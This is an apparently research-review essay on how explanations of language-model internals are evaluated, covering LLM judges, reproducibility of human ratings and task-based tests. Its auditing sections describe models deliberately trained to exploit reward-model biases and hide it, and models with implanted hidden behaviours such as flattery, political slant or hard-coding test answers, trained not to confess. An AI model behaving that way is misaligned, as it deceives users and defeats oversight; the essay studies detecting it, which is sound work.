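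Some of the other papers may have relied on earlier checks of the same judge. But 179 papers used both human raters and an LLM judge without comparing their results, and about three quarters of these had both assess at least one of the same qualities. Those papers could have made the comparison with little extra work.

Where researchers did compare LLM judges with people, agreement depended on the criterion. In 70 papers that Yang and colleagues examined by hand, LLM judges had moderately high correlations with people on overall quality. For fluency and coherence, the typical correlation was about 0.4 or lower, and results varied widely. The judges also agreed poorly with people on whether a text was useful for its task. Some of the low agreement on fluency may come from the human ratings, because researchers have defined fluency in many ways. Even so, a judge that works for overall quality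 may not work for narrower criteria.

Yang and colleagues used language models to extract most of their data and checked the results against human annotations. The model's answers about whether a paper had compared its LLM judge with human ratings matched the human annotators' answers for 89% of a sample of 90 papers. But the model extracted only about 4 individual results of those comparisons per paper, while people extracted about 14, mainly because the software that converted the papers to text had lost the tables. The researchers therefore used the model only to identify which papers had made the comparison. Without the check, they would have based their conclusions about fluency on less than a third of the available results.

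Interpretability researchers have made similar checks for some unit labels, as in *RouterInterp*, but have scrutinized descriptions of activations less. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and Lek and colleagues relied on LLM judges alone for the shares of false claims they reported. People could check a sample of these verdicts fairly easily, because the judge only had to compare each claim with a text.

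In the experiment that started an NLA's training from false descriptions, the judge rejected nearly all of the NLA's early claims, so it could evidently recognise plain falsehoods. The experiment doesn't show how often the judge rejected true claims, which matters just as much for the reported percentages.

### When the judge resembles the writer

A language model can write an explanation, use it to predict activations and grade the result. If similar models do all three jobs, they may make the same mistakes. A verbalizer that infers "Pakistan" from the name Mohammad Aziz may get full marks from a judge that makes the same inference.

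Shared mistakes also make judges look more reliable. Suppose two judges each give the wrong verdict on 20% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they always make the same errors, they agree 100% of the time but are still wrong on 20%. Adding a second judge from the same model family may therefore raise confidence in the verdicts without making them more accurate.

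The crowdsourced study of image neurons shows how hard it is to tell whether this has happened. Linear Explanations, the winning method, uses SigLIP to choose its labels. The researchers also used SigLIP to help select the five methods and the images for the raters, and they combined its estimates with the raters' answers. They also analysed the ratings without those estimates, using the fixed 5% instead. The table gives each method's average correlation with and without SigLIP's estimates.

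| Method | ResNet-50, fixed 5% | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ViT-B-16, fixed 5% | ViT-B-16, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first with or without SigLIP's estimates. But on ViT-B-16, its lead over CLIP-Dissect fell from 0.088 with the estimates to 0.009 without them. Without the estimates, that lead wasn't statistically significant for either network.

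This could be bias towards methods that use SigLIP, because SigLIP may detect a concept in the same images when it chooses a label and when it helps to grade one. It could also be a real difference that noisy ratings had hidden. Rating errors pull all the correlations towards zero, so better estimates should raise them all and widen the gaps. Methods that don't use SigLIP also gained, and INVERT's score on ResNet-50 rose by half, proportionally more than the score of Linear Explanations.

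The researchers' trial showed that SigLIP's estimates brought the results closer to the truth, but it can't settle the matter because its labels came from the images' existing categories and SigLIP hadn't helped to choose them. Replacing SigLIP with its successor, SigLIP 2, hardly changed the results, but the two models may well share many mistakes. Repeating the analysis with estimates from an unrelated model would be a better test.

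Language-model explanations are also often judged by the model that wrote them, or by one from the same family. GPT-4 both wrote and scored the labels for GPT-2's neurons, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did both for the automatic labels in Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison with experts. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, the warm-start writer, the verbalizer and the judge were all Claude models, whereas Lek and colleagues used a judge from a different developer than the NLAs they tested. Having both judges grade the same descriptions, and people grade a sample of them, would show how much the choice of judge matters.

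That comparison would work only for claims about the text. To test whether an LLM judge can accurately grade claims about the model's thinking, researchers need models for which they know the answer, such as those trained to hide a secret word.

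## What papers report and what can be repeated

To judge a set of ratings, a reader has to know who gave them, what the raters were asked and which texts they read. NLG papers often left these details out, and researchers who tried to repeat the evaluations usually couldn't find enough information to begin. Interpretability researchers have published more of their materials, which is how outsiders found several of the faults in their scores. But many of their evaluations depend on proprietary models, which makes the evaluations hard for others to repeat.

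### Details missing from NLG papers

*Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) covers 89 papers from two 2018 conferences. Only 55% of the papers gave the number of participants in the evaluation, and 18% described them. Of the papers with a human evaluation, 12.5% reported how well the raters agreed, usually with a value between 0.3 and 0.5. A third tested whether their results were statistically significant.

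Among papers that gave numbers, the median was four raters and 100 texts. With so few raters, one person can decide the result. Suppose a new system averages a rating of 4.1 and an old one 3.9. If three of the four raters scored the systems equally and the fourth scored the new one 0.8 points higher, the fourth rater's taste accounts for the whole difference. A reader who doesn't know the number of raters has no reason to suspect this.

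The ReproHum project set out to learn which properties of a human evaluation make its results easier to reproduce. To do this, it needed published evaluations to repeat. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes the project's search for them.

1. The team found 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 that contained the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants".
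2. They removed papers with no new human evaluation and those that would be too hard to repeat, for example because they needed doctors as raters or would cost more than $2,000. This left 116.
3. Fewer than 5% of the 116 could be repeated from public information, so the team emailed the authors of all of them. They got replies for 39%.
4. Authors of 20 papers, containing 28 experiments, sent enough to continue. After further rounds of questions, the team had every detail it wanted for 20 experiments from 15 papers, or 13% of the 116.

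Most often, authors who replied but couldn't help had left the job where they did the work, usually a graduate student position, and the files were gone. Some in commercial research groups couldn't share the information for business reasons. The 13% figure probably underestimates how many evaluations someone could repeat in principle, because some authors who never replied may still have their files. But for anyone outside the original team, it makes little difference whether the files are lost or the author doesn't reply.

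The team chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five of them, some of which made the original conclusions unreliable. It then gave up its original plan, and now corrects and standardises an evaluation, runs it twice, and compares the two new runs with each other instead of with the published result.

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) checked the 5% figure in a companion paper, *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*. They randomly sampled 20 further papers, containing 26 experiments, and used only public material. For one of the 20 papers, they could find both the texts that raters saw and the form that raters filled in. The table compares these 26 experiments with the 28 whose authors had helped.

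| Detail | Clear from public material (of 26) | Clear with authors' help (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 26 | 28 |
| Number of raters | 14 | 23 |
| Texts per rater | 13 | 24 |
| Whether raters saw definitions of the criteria | 5 | 25 |
| Whether raters got instructions or worked examples | 3 | 23 |
| Whether raters had a training session | 1 | 24 |

The two groups contain different papers, and authors who answer emails may also keep better records. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that authors had much of the missing information but didn't publish it. Authors nearly always described the data and the task, but they left out what the raters saw and did, which readers most need to tell whether "fluency" meant grammar or general quality.

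### Results of repeated evaluations

Belz and colleagues call an experiment *repeatable* if someone else can run it again with the same design, and its results *reproducible* if doing so gives the same scores or supports the same conclusions.

In a collection of studies that repeated earlier human evaluations, the closest match came from the simplest task, in which people chose which of two stances a text expressed. Scores on most of the other criteria, such as grammaticality and coverage of the input, varied much more. In five repeats that compared systems, the scores mostly correlated positively with the original ones, but no repeat ranked the systems in the original order on every criterion.

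One repeat study ranked the systems in the opposite order from the original for both grammaticality and preservation of meaning. This is probably less serious than it sounds. The correlations were exactly −1, which suggests that only two systems were compared, so a small change in scores could have reversed their order. The second team also used a ten-point scale instead of the original five-point one.

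The repeat study most relevant to interpretability is about machine-written explanations. In the original study, people ranked three explanations of why a news claim was true or false, one written by journalists and two by different versions of a language model. In the repeat, *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024), three PhD students ranked the explanations of 40 claims by how well they covered the important points. The table gives the average ranks, where 1 is best.

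| Explanation | Original raters | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 1.48 | 1.58 |
| Model also trained to judge the claim | 1.68 | 1.83 |
| Model trained only to explain | 1.89 | 2.03 |

The order was the same, so the main conclusion held. Individual judgments were much less stable. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.26 among the original raters and 0.35 among the new ones, and one new rater ranked the better model above the human writers. Averaging over 40 claims removed enough of this noise to recover the order of three systems, but one rater's opinion of one explanation is not reliable enough to use alone. The repeat also tested only one of the original criteria, coverage. Raters can check coverage by reading, so the result doesn't show whether people could reliably judge if an explanation is true of a model.

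Other repeats have failed. In *ReproHum #0927-03*, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser could not reproduce an evaluation of the fluency of machine-written text. They had limited information about the original study and no access to its participants or their individual responses, so the failure is hard to interpret. The original result may have been due to chance, or the second group may have understood the task differently.

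### Errors that authors don't mention

Average scores also don't show what a system gets wrong. For *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it*, Van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues (2021) had planned to classify the errors described in NLG papers, but too few papers described any. In conferences from 2010, 2015 and 2020, they found 71 papers that presented a text-generating system and so could have included an error analysis. In an error analysis, as they define it, annotators find the errors in a sample of texts, sort them into categories and count them.

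Five of the 71 papers included an error analysis: none of the 16 from 2010, one of the 20 from 2015 and four of the 35 from 2020. More than half of the papers didn't mention any errors.

Interpretability researchers have done better here, at least for open-ended descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported separate rates for claims about themes, named entities and details, which is much of what van Miltenburg and colleagues ask for. OpenAI also acknowledged that most of its neuron labels scored poorly.

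Error analysis of activation descriptions faces a problem that van Miltenburg and colleagues describe for ordinary NLG. If a footballer scores three goals but the database records one, a perfect system will write a false match report because the data are wrong. Similarly, if the target model represents a text incorrectly, a faithful description of its activation will be false of the text, and a judge who compares the description with the text will count this as the verbalizer's error. For this reason, van Miltenburg and colleagues prefer to describe what is wrong with an output and avoid words such as "hallucination", which imply a cause that nobody can determine from the output alone.

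They also advise on which texts to examine. A random sample gives the least biased estimate of how often errors occur, while a sample of difficult or low-scoring cases finds more errors for the same effort. Either is reasonable if researchers report which they used. The rabbit couplet and the Korean chronicle illustrate well what an NLA can do, but hand-picked cases can't show how often it does so.

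### The Human Evaluation Datasheet

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet* (Shimorina and Belz, 2022) provides a standard form for recording how a human evaluation was done. It has 29 questions about the experiment and 17 more for each quality rated, so a study of three qualities would need 80 answers. The questions cover the system, the choice of texts, the raters, the experimental design and research ethics. For each quality, researchers copy in the exact definition that raters saw and give the size of the rating scale.

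Some of the questions would be useful for interpretability because they make researchers decide what they are measuring. One is whether raters judge a text on its own, against the system's input, or against something outside the system. A verbalizer's input is an activation, which no rater can interpret. When a judge checks an NLA's description against the source text, the correct answer is therefore "something outside the system". Researchers who had to give that answer would find it harder to present the result as a test of whether the description matches the activation.

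Few researchers had adopted the datasheet when Shimorina and Belz described its first year. All the participants in a shared task on reproducing evaluations completed it, as did the researchers whose studies they were reproducing, but it was used only three other times. Loakman and Lin published a completed sheet in 2024, but as participants in ReproHum, a project that Belz helps to lead. Shimorina and Belz acknowledged that filling in the form takes considerable work and mainly benefits later researchers. They expected people to avoid it unless a conference required it, and were preparing a version that would take half the effort.

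Conferences now require shorter checklists. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, compared two of them, from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, with 22 concerns about evaluation that researchers have raised since 1981. The ACL checklist at least partly addresses eight of these concerns, and the NeurIPS checklist six. For human evaluation, both require the instructions given to participants and details of their pay. Neither has an item on whether the reference answers are correct, or on whether a metric favours text that resembles its underlying model's output. An interpretability paper could therefore satisfy either checklist without discussing whether its judge and its verbalizer make the same mistakes.

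Authors can also *preregister* an evaluation, which means putting their answers to such questions on record before collecting the results. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists 20 questions based on the datasheet, including how the authors will select texts and what raters will see. A researcher who has committed to 100 random descriptions can't replace the worst of them later, or change the definition of "accurate" after reading them.

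At least one interpretability paper, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, preregistered a test. The test checked whether a positional clue had changed the ranking of features and found that it had not. An effect on the ranking would have strengthened the paper's main argument, which is that clues like this inflate scores. Preregistration gives readers some assurance that the researchers didn't run several versions of the test and report the one they preferred.

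### Evaluation of unit labels in the research literature

*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys research on explanations of neurons, SAE features and other parts of language models. Its overview of evaluation methods includes 20 studies. Twelve tested whether a language model could predict a unit's behaviour from its label, by simulation or a similar method. Seven used human evaluation, and three tested whether a label predicted the unit's effect on the output.

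The figure of seven is slightly low. It leaves out the human ratings that Paulo and colleagues collected, perhaps because the survey cites a 2024 version of their paper. But Feldhus and Kopf also conclude that human evaluation is less common in this field than in related areas of language research. They suggest that it is difficult and expensive to say what a unit with several meanings does, and that researchers have mostly written explanations for experts debugging a model.

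People in the seven studies also judged different things, including correctness, readability, plausibility, faithfulness, and whether a unit stands for one concept or several. The confusion over criteria is milder than in NLG because most of these names refer to recognisably different questions, but a result on one still can't confirm a result on another.

Feldhus and Kopf recommend a shared benchmark containing units with agreed "gold" descriptions. Such a benchmark would make methods easier to compare, but researchers might find it hard to agree on the descriptions. Experts' labels did badly in Parkhamchuk and Payne's study, and many features may have no clean description. It would be safer to start with units whose function researchers already know, such as the final-layer neurons that Oikarinen and colleagues used.

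### Who judged the explanations

The survey classifies studies by method but does not count how many reported the number of raters or the agreement between them, so interpretability has no figure equivalent to the 55% in NLG. The table compares six of the studies discussed in earlier sections.

| Study | What was judged | Judge | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | Labels for GPT-2's neurons | Contractors | Is the label correct for text that strongly activates the neuron? | People preferred labels with higher simulation scores |
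| Paulo and colleagues | 81 labels, with 700 passages | People | How well does the label fit the passage? | 0.69 between people and fuzzing scores |
| *From Input to Output* | Explanations of 40 SAE features | Two interpretability researchers | Is the explanation plausible? | 0.865 between the two researchers |
| *Beyond Top Activations* | 1,000 labels for image neurons | Three crowdworkers per image | Does the image show what the label describes? | Kappa of 0.27 and 0.19 among crowdworkers |
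| Karvonen and colleagues | Answers about 20 Taboo models | Comparison with the secret word | Did the oracle name the word? | No rater needed |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claims about the text in NLA descriptions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Does the text support the claim? | No comparison with people |

The figures in the last column are not comparable. The 0.865 shows that two people gave similar ratings, while the 0.69 shows that an automatic score ranked labels much as people did. Interpreting the second kind of figure requires the first, because disagreement among people limits how closely any score can match their judgments.

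Small samples add uncertainty of their own. For a correlation r measured on n items, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

tanh( artanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3) )

where artanh is a function that spreads out values near 1 and tanh reverses it. With 81 labels, a correlation of 0.69 has an interval of about 0.55 to 0.79. The correlation of 0.60 that Paulo and colleagues found for simulation has an interval of about 0.44 to 0.72. The two overlap a good deal, so the evidence that fuzzing tracks people better than simulation is weaker than the figures alone suggest. A proper test would use the fact that both scores come from the same labels, which requires the individual ratings as well as the two averages.

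Karvonen and colleagues' Taboo test avoids most of these problems. Anyone can check whether an oracle wrote "tree", so the number of raters and the wording of their instructions don't matter. But such tests exist only for models in which researchers have planted an answer.

### What outsiders can repeat

Interpretability researchers have had much more to work with than NLG researchers, who often couldn't obtain the texts that raters had judged. OpenAI published its labels for GPT-2's neurons, and Huang and colleagues used 300 of them to show that labels with high simulation scores still had many errors. Neuronpedia stores the passages from its fuzzing tests, which let another researcher discover that counting marks worked better than reading the labels. Anthropic released NLAs for four open models, which Lek and colleagues and Dingeto then examined. All of these researchers criticized the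 original work, and none could have done their checks from the papers alone.

Released code makes an evaluation repeatable, but its results may still not be reproducible. Running the same scorer on the same stored passages should give nearly the same numbers. However, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that a new random draw of passages could almost completely change which features scored best. Rerunning the scorer on the stored passages would never reveal this, so it is better to test the results on a new draw.

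Proprietary models also make explanations hard to reproduce. Feldhus and Kopf list 14 studies in which a language model wrote the explanations, and 12 used only proprietary models, such as GPT-4 or Gemini. Feldhus and Kopf also note that explanations are highly sensitive to the prompt and the choice of model. A company can withdraw or update its model at any time, and then nobody can reproduce the labels, even with the original prompt. Paulo and colleagues used Claude but also Llama 3.1 70B, which anyone can keep a copy of.

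The problem is worse when the target model is proprietary. For Claude Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of an NLA's claims about themes, but people outside Anthropic can't record that model's activations. They can test the NLAs for open models, as Lek and colleagues did, but those are different verbalizers for much smaller target models. The NLG authors who couldn't share their materials for business reasons were in a similar position, but here the restriction affects the models that safety audits are about.

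A company could allow a partial check without releasing the model by publishing a random sample of source texts with the descriptions, the judge's verdicts and the judge's prompt. Other people could then grade the same claims and see how often they agreed with the judge. They would not need the activations, because they would only be checking whether the text supports each claim. They could not check claims about what the model believes or intends, because that requires experiments on the model itself.

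## Whether explanations help anyone predict or find something

An explanation can be accurate and still make no difference to an audit. *Task-based evaluation* tests directly whether it makes a difference. Researchers give people or software agents a task, provide the explanation to only some of them, and compare the results. NLG researchers have seldom done this because it is slow and expensive. Their best-known attempt produced a disappointing result that rating the texts would not have revealed.

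### The stop-smoking letters

STOP was a program from the University of Aberdeen that wrote personalised letters to smokers based on their answers to a four-page questionnaire. Someone who smoked to cope with stress, for example, got a paragraph about stress. Reiter, Robertson and colleagues tested the letters on 2,553 smokers, whom they split at random into three groups (*Using a Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate an NLG System*).

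| Letter | Smokers | Confirmed to have quit after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 857 | 30 (3.5%) |
| Same text for everyone | 846 | 37 (4.4%) |
| Thanks for taking part, no advice | 850 | 22 (2.6%) |

The team counted people as having quit only if a saliva test confirmed it. The standard letter was roughly the one STOP produced from a blank questionnaire, so comparing the top two rows isolates the effect of personalisation. There is no sign that it helped. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.7 points worse to 1.0 point better for personalised letters, which rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

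STOP looked better on other measures. Smokers were more likely to remember the personalised letter than the standard one (67% versus 44%) and to have kept it (30% versus 19%). A researcher who had measured only these would probably have reported a success.

The trial took 20 months and cost about £75,000, but it couldn't show why personalisation failed. One possible reason is that every standard letter contained practical tips on how to stop smoking, while STOP's rules included them in only a third of the personalised letters. Lennox, Osman and colleagues (2001) published the medical results in *Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters*.

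Such trials are still very rare in language research, according to Reiter's 2026 review, which gives a recent example of what tests without real users can miss. Language models answered health queries well when given a written scenario or talking to a simulated patient, but much worse when talking to real people. Similarly, a description that an LLM judge rates as informative could fail to help an auditor.

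### Predicting answers to related questions

An explanation of why a model did something should help a reader predict what it will do in a slightly different case. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this *counterfactual simulatability*. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model. The main score is

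precision = number of related questions where the reader's expectation matches the model's answer / number where the explanation leads to an expectation

GPT-4, for instance, answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca and explained that people in Muslim countries don't commonly eat pork. But it answered no when asked whether pork belly was hard to find there. On yes-or-no questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%. Precision fell from 83% to 38% when Chen and colleagues made a model justify an answer it hadn't chosen, so the test can detect a bad explanation. Precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations, which is direct evidence against relying on plausibility.

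A precision of 80% doesn't show how much the explanation helped, since a reader might have guessed many of the answers without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a protocol for measuring this. A predictor guesses the model's answer to the related question, first without the explanation and then with it. The explanation's *uplift* is the improvement between the two guesses. The first guess serves as the control, as the standard letter did in the stop-smoking trial.

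### The CHIVE experiments

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) measured the uplift from activation oracles, NLAs and SAE features. All four authors had helped develop activation oracles, and three had also worked on NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result. Most earlier tests of this kind involved planting a hint in the prompt and asking whether it had changed the answer. The team instead built CHIVE, a pipeline that looks for odd behaviour in ordinary use and identifies its cause.

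1. The target model writes 30 responses to each of about 4,700 prompts, most of them from real conversations between users and chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single response.
3. An Opus agent tries to find the cause by editing the prompt, usually in 10 to 15 different ways. After each edit the target writes 30 new responses, and another model answers the fixed question for each.
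4. A judge scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation, and the pipeline keeps explanations that score at least 8 out of 10.

The agent's explanation may still be partly wrong, so the researchers use the measured effects of the edits as the correct answers. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured rate moved by at least 50 points and as false if it moved by at most 15. With only 30 responses per prompt, chance alone can easily move a rate by 10 points, so discarding the cases in between removes most of the doubtful ones.

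In one investigation, a user had asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script that contained this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

randomNum(10, 2) picks a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, multiplies it by 10 and rounds down, which gives a whole number from 0 to 9. It then adds 2, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma said the result was between 2 and 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses (87%). The agent suspected that the names "max" and "min" caused the error. The table shows four of the agent's edits and the label the rule would give a claim about each.

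| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Rename "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" | 3% | True |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 57% | Discarded |
| Add a comment explaining what each one does | 73% | False |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | False |

The false claims are plausible because the agent tested only ideas it thought might be right. Filters removed claims with vague causes, results that didn't repeat, or edits that changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims for Gemma and 1,497 for a second target, Qwen3 8B.

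Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the *transcript-only baseline*, it saw only the conversation and the claim. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to one tool. Depending on the condition, it could query an activation oracle about a stretch of the transcript, or get NLA descriptions or SAE feature labels for up to 32 tokens per call. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the Gemma test with predictors from two other companies.

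| Evidence | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three predictors, and Gemini did much worse with the NLA. No tool helped on Qwen3 8B either, where Opus was the only predictor tested. To try to overturn the result, the researchers varied the number of tool calls and tokens, removed the filters, and had Claude Fable 5 optimise each tool's prompts overnight, but they still found no improvement.

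Opus did use the tools. With the NLA, it changed its verdict on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and more than four in five of those changes were towards "this edit will have no effect". Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

That shift makes sense given what the descriptions contained. Each claim is that something in the prompt drives the behaviour. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For 479 claims whose edit did change the behaviour, an LLM judge checked whether the NLA outputs Opus had read stated the causal link. They did for three claims (0.6%), and checking the description of every token in the transcripts raised this only to 1.2%. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only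 prediction improved its score by just 0.001, because almost everything useful in them was already visible in the transcript.

In one case the descriptions were plausible but misleading. A user asked about goals on the streaming site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. But the NLA descriptions mentioned examples of famous streamers, and xQc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. With only the transcript, Opus had leaned towards the right answer.

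The NLA helped in another case, where Gemma recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot even though MiniLM can't generate text. The claim was that asking for a chatbot that replies in natural language would change the recommendation. None of the NLA's descriptions mentioned the difference between models that can generate text and those that can't, so Opus correctly inferred that the request wouldn't change the recommendation.

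### Finding a hidden objective

An *auditing game* is a harder test than judging a claim. Researchers train a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and an auditor has to find it without being told what it is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that an earlier team had trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

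The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to discover that Haiku had learned that its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models. Reporting a habit, such as adding chocolate to recipes, was not enough. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA and no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Without NLAs, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got Haiku to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the response and found the addition described as a known reward-model bias.

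The NLA clearly helped, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent found. When the agent could search the documents Haiku was first trained on, searching worked well by itself and the NLA added nothing.

Several choices favoured the NLA. The researchers trained it at the layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias, and NLAs from a later layer never mentioned the concept. An auditor of a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The team also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because the old rules had undervalued it. That change seems fair, but it most helps agents with tools that provide such evidence.

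The verbalizer also began as a copy of the altered Haiku, so it had learned about the fictional study too. It might have recalled the study when it received an activation about chocolate, much as the verbalizers in Li and colleagues' experiments supplied facts that only the verbalizers had learned. This wouldn't matter to an auditor who only wants a lead, since the copy's knowledge came from the target, but the description would then be useful without being faithful to that activation. Running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku would help show whether it read the study from the activation or recalled it from its own training.

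### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A single altered model could be unusually easy or hard to audit. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or opposing AI regulation. They implanted each behaviour using either documents that described it or example conversations that showed it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times per tool and submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each run.

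With conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58% without looking inside the target model. In this tool, a helper model wrote varied text openings, and the target continued them as plain text instead of as a chat assistant, which often brought out things it wouldn't say in conversation.

The tools that use activations helped only on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the milder training against confession. On those models, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. Activation oracles were among the strongest, and SAE features were of little use. The tools made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations. On models with the stronger training against confession, agents with these tools did about 4 points worse than agents without them.

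Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce the right evidence without helping the agent. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The SAE features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never looked for hard-coded answers. The evidence did help on an easy model that opposed AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone, 8 with SAE features and 14 with an activation oracle. It succeeded in 15 with the best tools that only prompt the model.

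Plain prompting works well, which makes it hard to show that an interpretability tool is needed. *Pando* (2026) points out that many tests let the auditor question the target without limit, so hidden information often comes out without such tools. Its test limits the number of questions and scores each interpretability method by how much it improves predictions over questioning alone.

### The model that answered in Russian

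The best evidence that NLAs help in real work comes from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language, a behaviour nobody had implanted on purpose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts, in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the NLA descriptions mentioned the coming language well before the switch, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA was probably not naming languages at random.

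The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne" in one prompt, so the word "vodka" can't fully explain the Russian reply. The descriptions led the researchers to the faulty training data, which paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

The discovery was real and useful, but there was no comparison group, so it isn't clear that the NLA was necessary. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by describing the behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asking for five possible causes. Opus 4.1 named the faulty training data among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six of the ten. When they repeated the test with three other cases from the NLA paper, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 80% of the time.

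These results weaken the claim that the NLA found something nobody would have thought of, but they don't show that it was useless. People who already knew the causes wrote the descriptions, and may have unintentionally made the causes easier to guess. A list of guesses also leaves an auditor to decide which one to pursue, and the early mentions of Russian were a good reason to look at the training data first.

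Activation oracles have been harder to use in practice. Researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tried them on various safety-related tasks with Qwen3 models. When they asked why a model was about to change its line of reasoning, only about 10% of the answers were both correct and specific. After they removed cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text, about 5% remained. In another test, they took identical phrases from problems with and without a missing piece of information, and the oracle gave the same verdict on both in 53 of 54 cases.

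The oracles did better in some tests. They scored 66% on 15 multiple-choice questions about changes of reasoning, against 47% for a model given only the words at that point. They also detected when the researchers had added a faint "pirate" concept to the activations, before it visibly affected the text. Many of these tests were small, and improved oracles may do better. But Karvonen and colleagues trained additional oracles for Qwen3 8B on new data and still found no uplift on the CHIVE claims.

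### Why the results conflict

Karvonen and colleagues emphasise the explanation that implanted behaviours leave unusual traces. When a model trained to hide a secret word processes a prompt that doesn't contain it, an auditor can look for any concept that seems out of place. A mention of reward-model bias also stands out in a description of an omelette recipe. By contrast, two ordinary words in the prompt caused the randomNum error. Any description of that code would probably mention them, whether or not they caused the error.

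Success may be easier to predict from whether the activation contains a relevant concept that the text doesn't than from whether the behaviour was implanted or natural. Nobody intended the language switching, yet the NLA gave a useful lead because "Russian" appeared in its descriptions before anything in the prompt suggested it. Most of the AuditBench models, by contrast, had implanted behaviours that the tools didn't help to find. The oracles' success with the faint pirate concept also fits this explanation. However, none of these experiments was designed to test it, and they differ in many other ways.

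CHIVE also restricted the predictor, which could read activations but couldn't change them or send the target a new prompt. Either would have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. In the auditing games, an agent that found a lead could question the model about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs this way, as a source of ideas to check by other means, so CHIVE tested the descriptions without the recommended checks.

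The restriction can't explain the whole result. The baseline worked under the same limits, and a description that stated the cause of a behaviour would have helped without any further experiment. But there may have been little room for improvement. After the researchers trained Qwen3 8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, it scored only about as well as Opus did from the transcript. Some of the remaining claims may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

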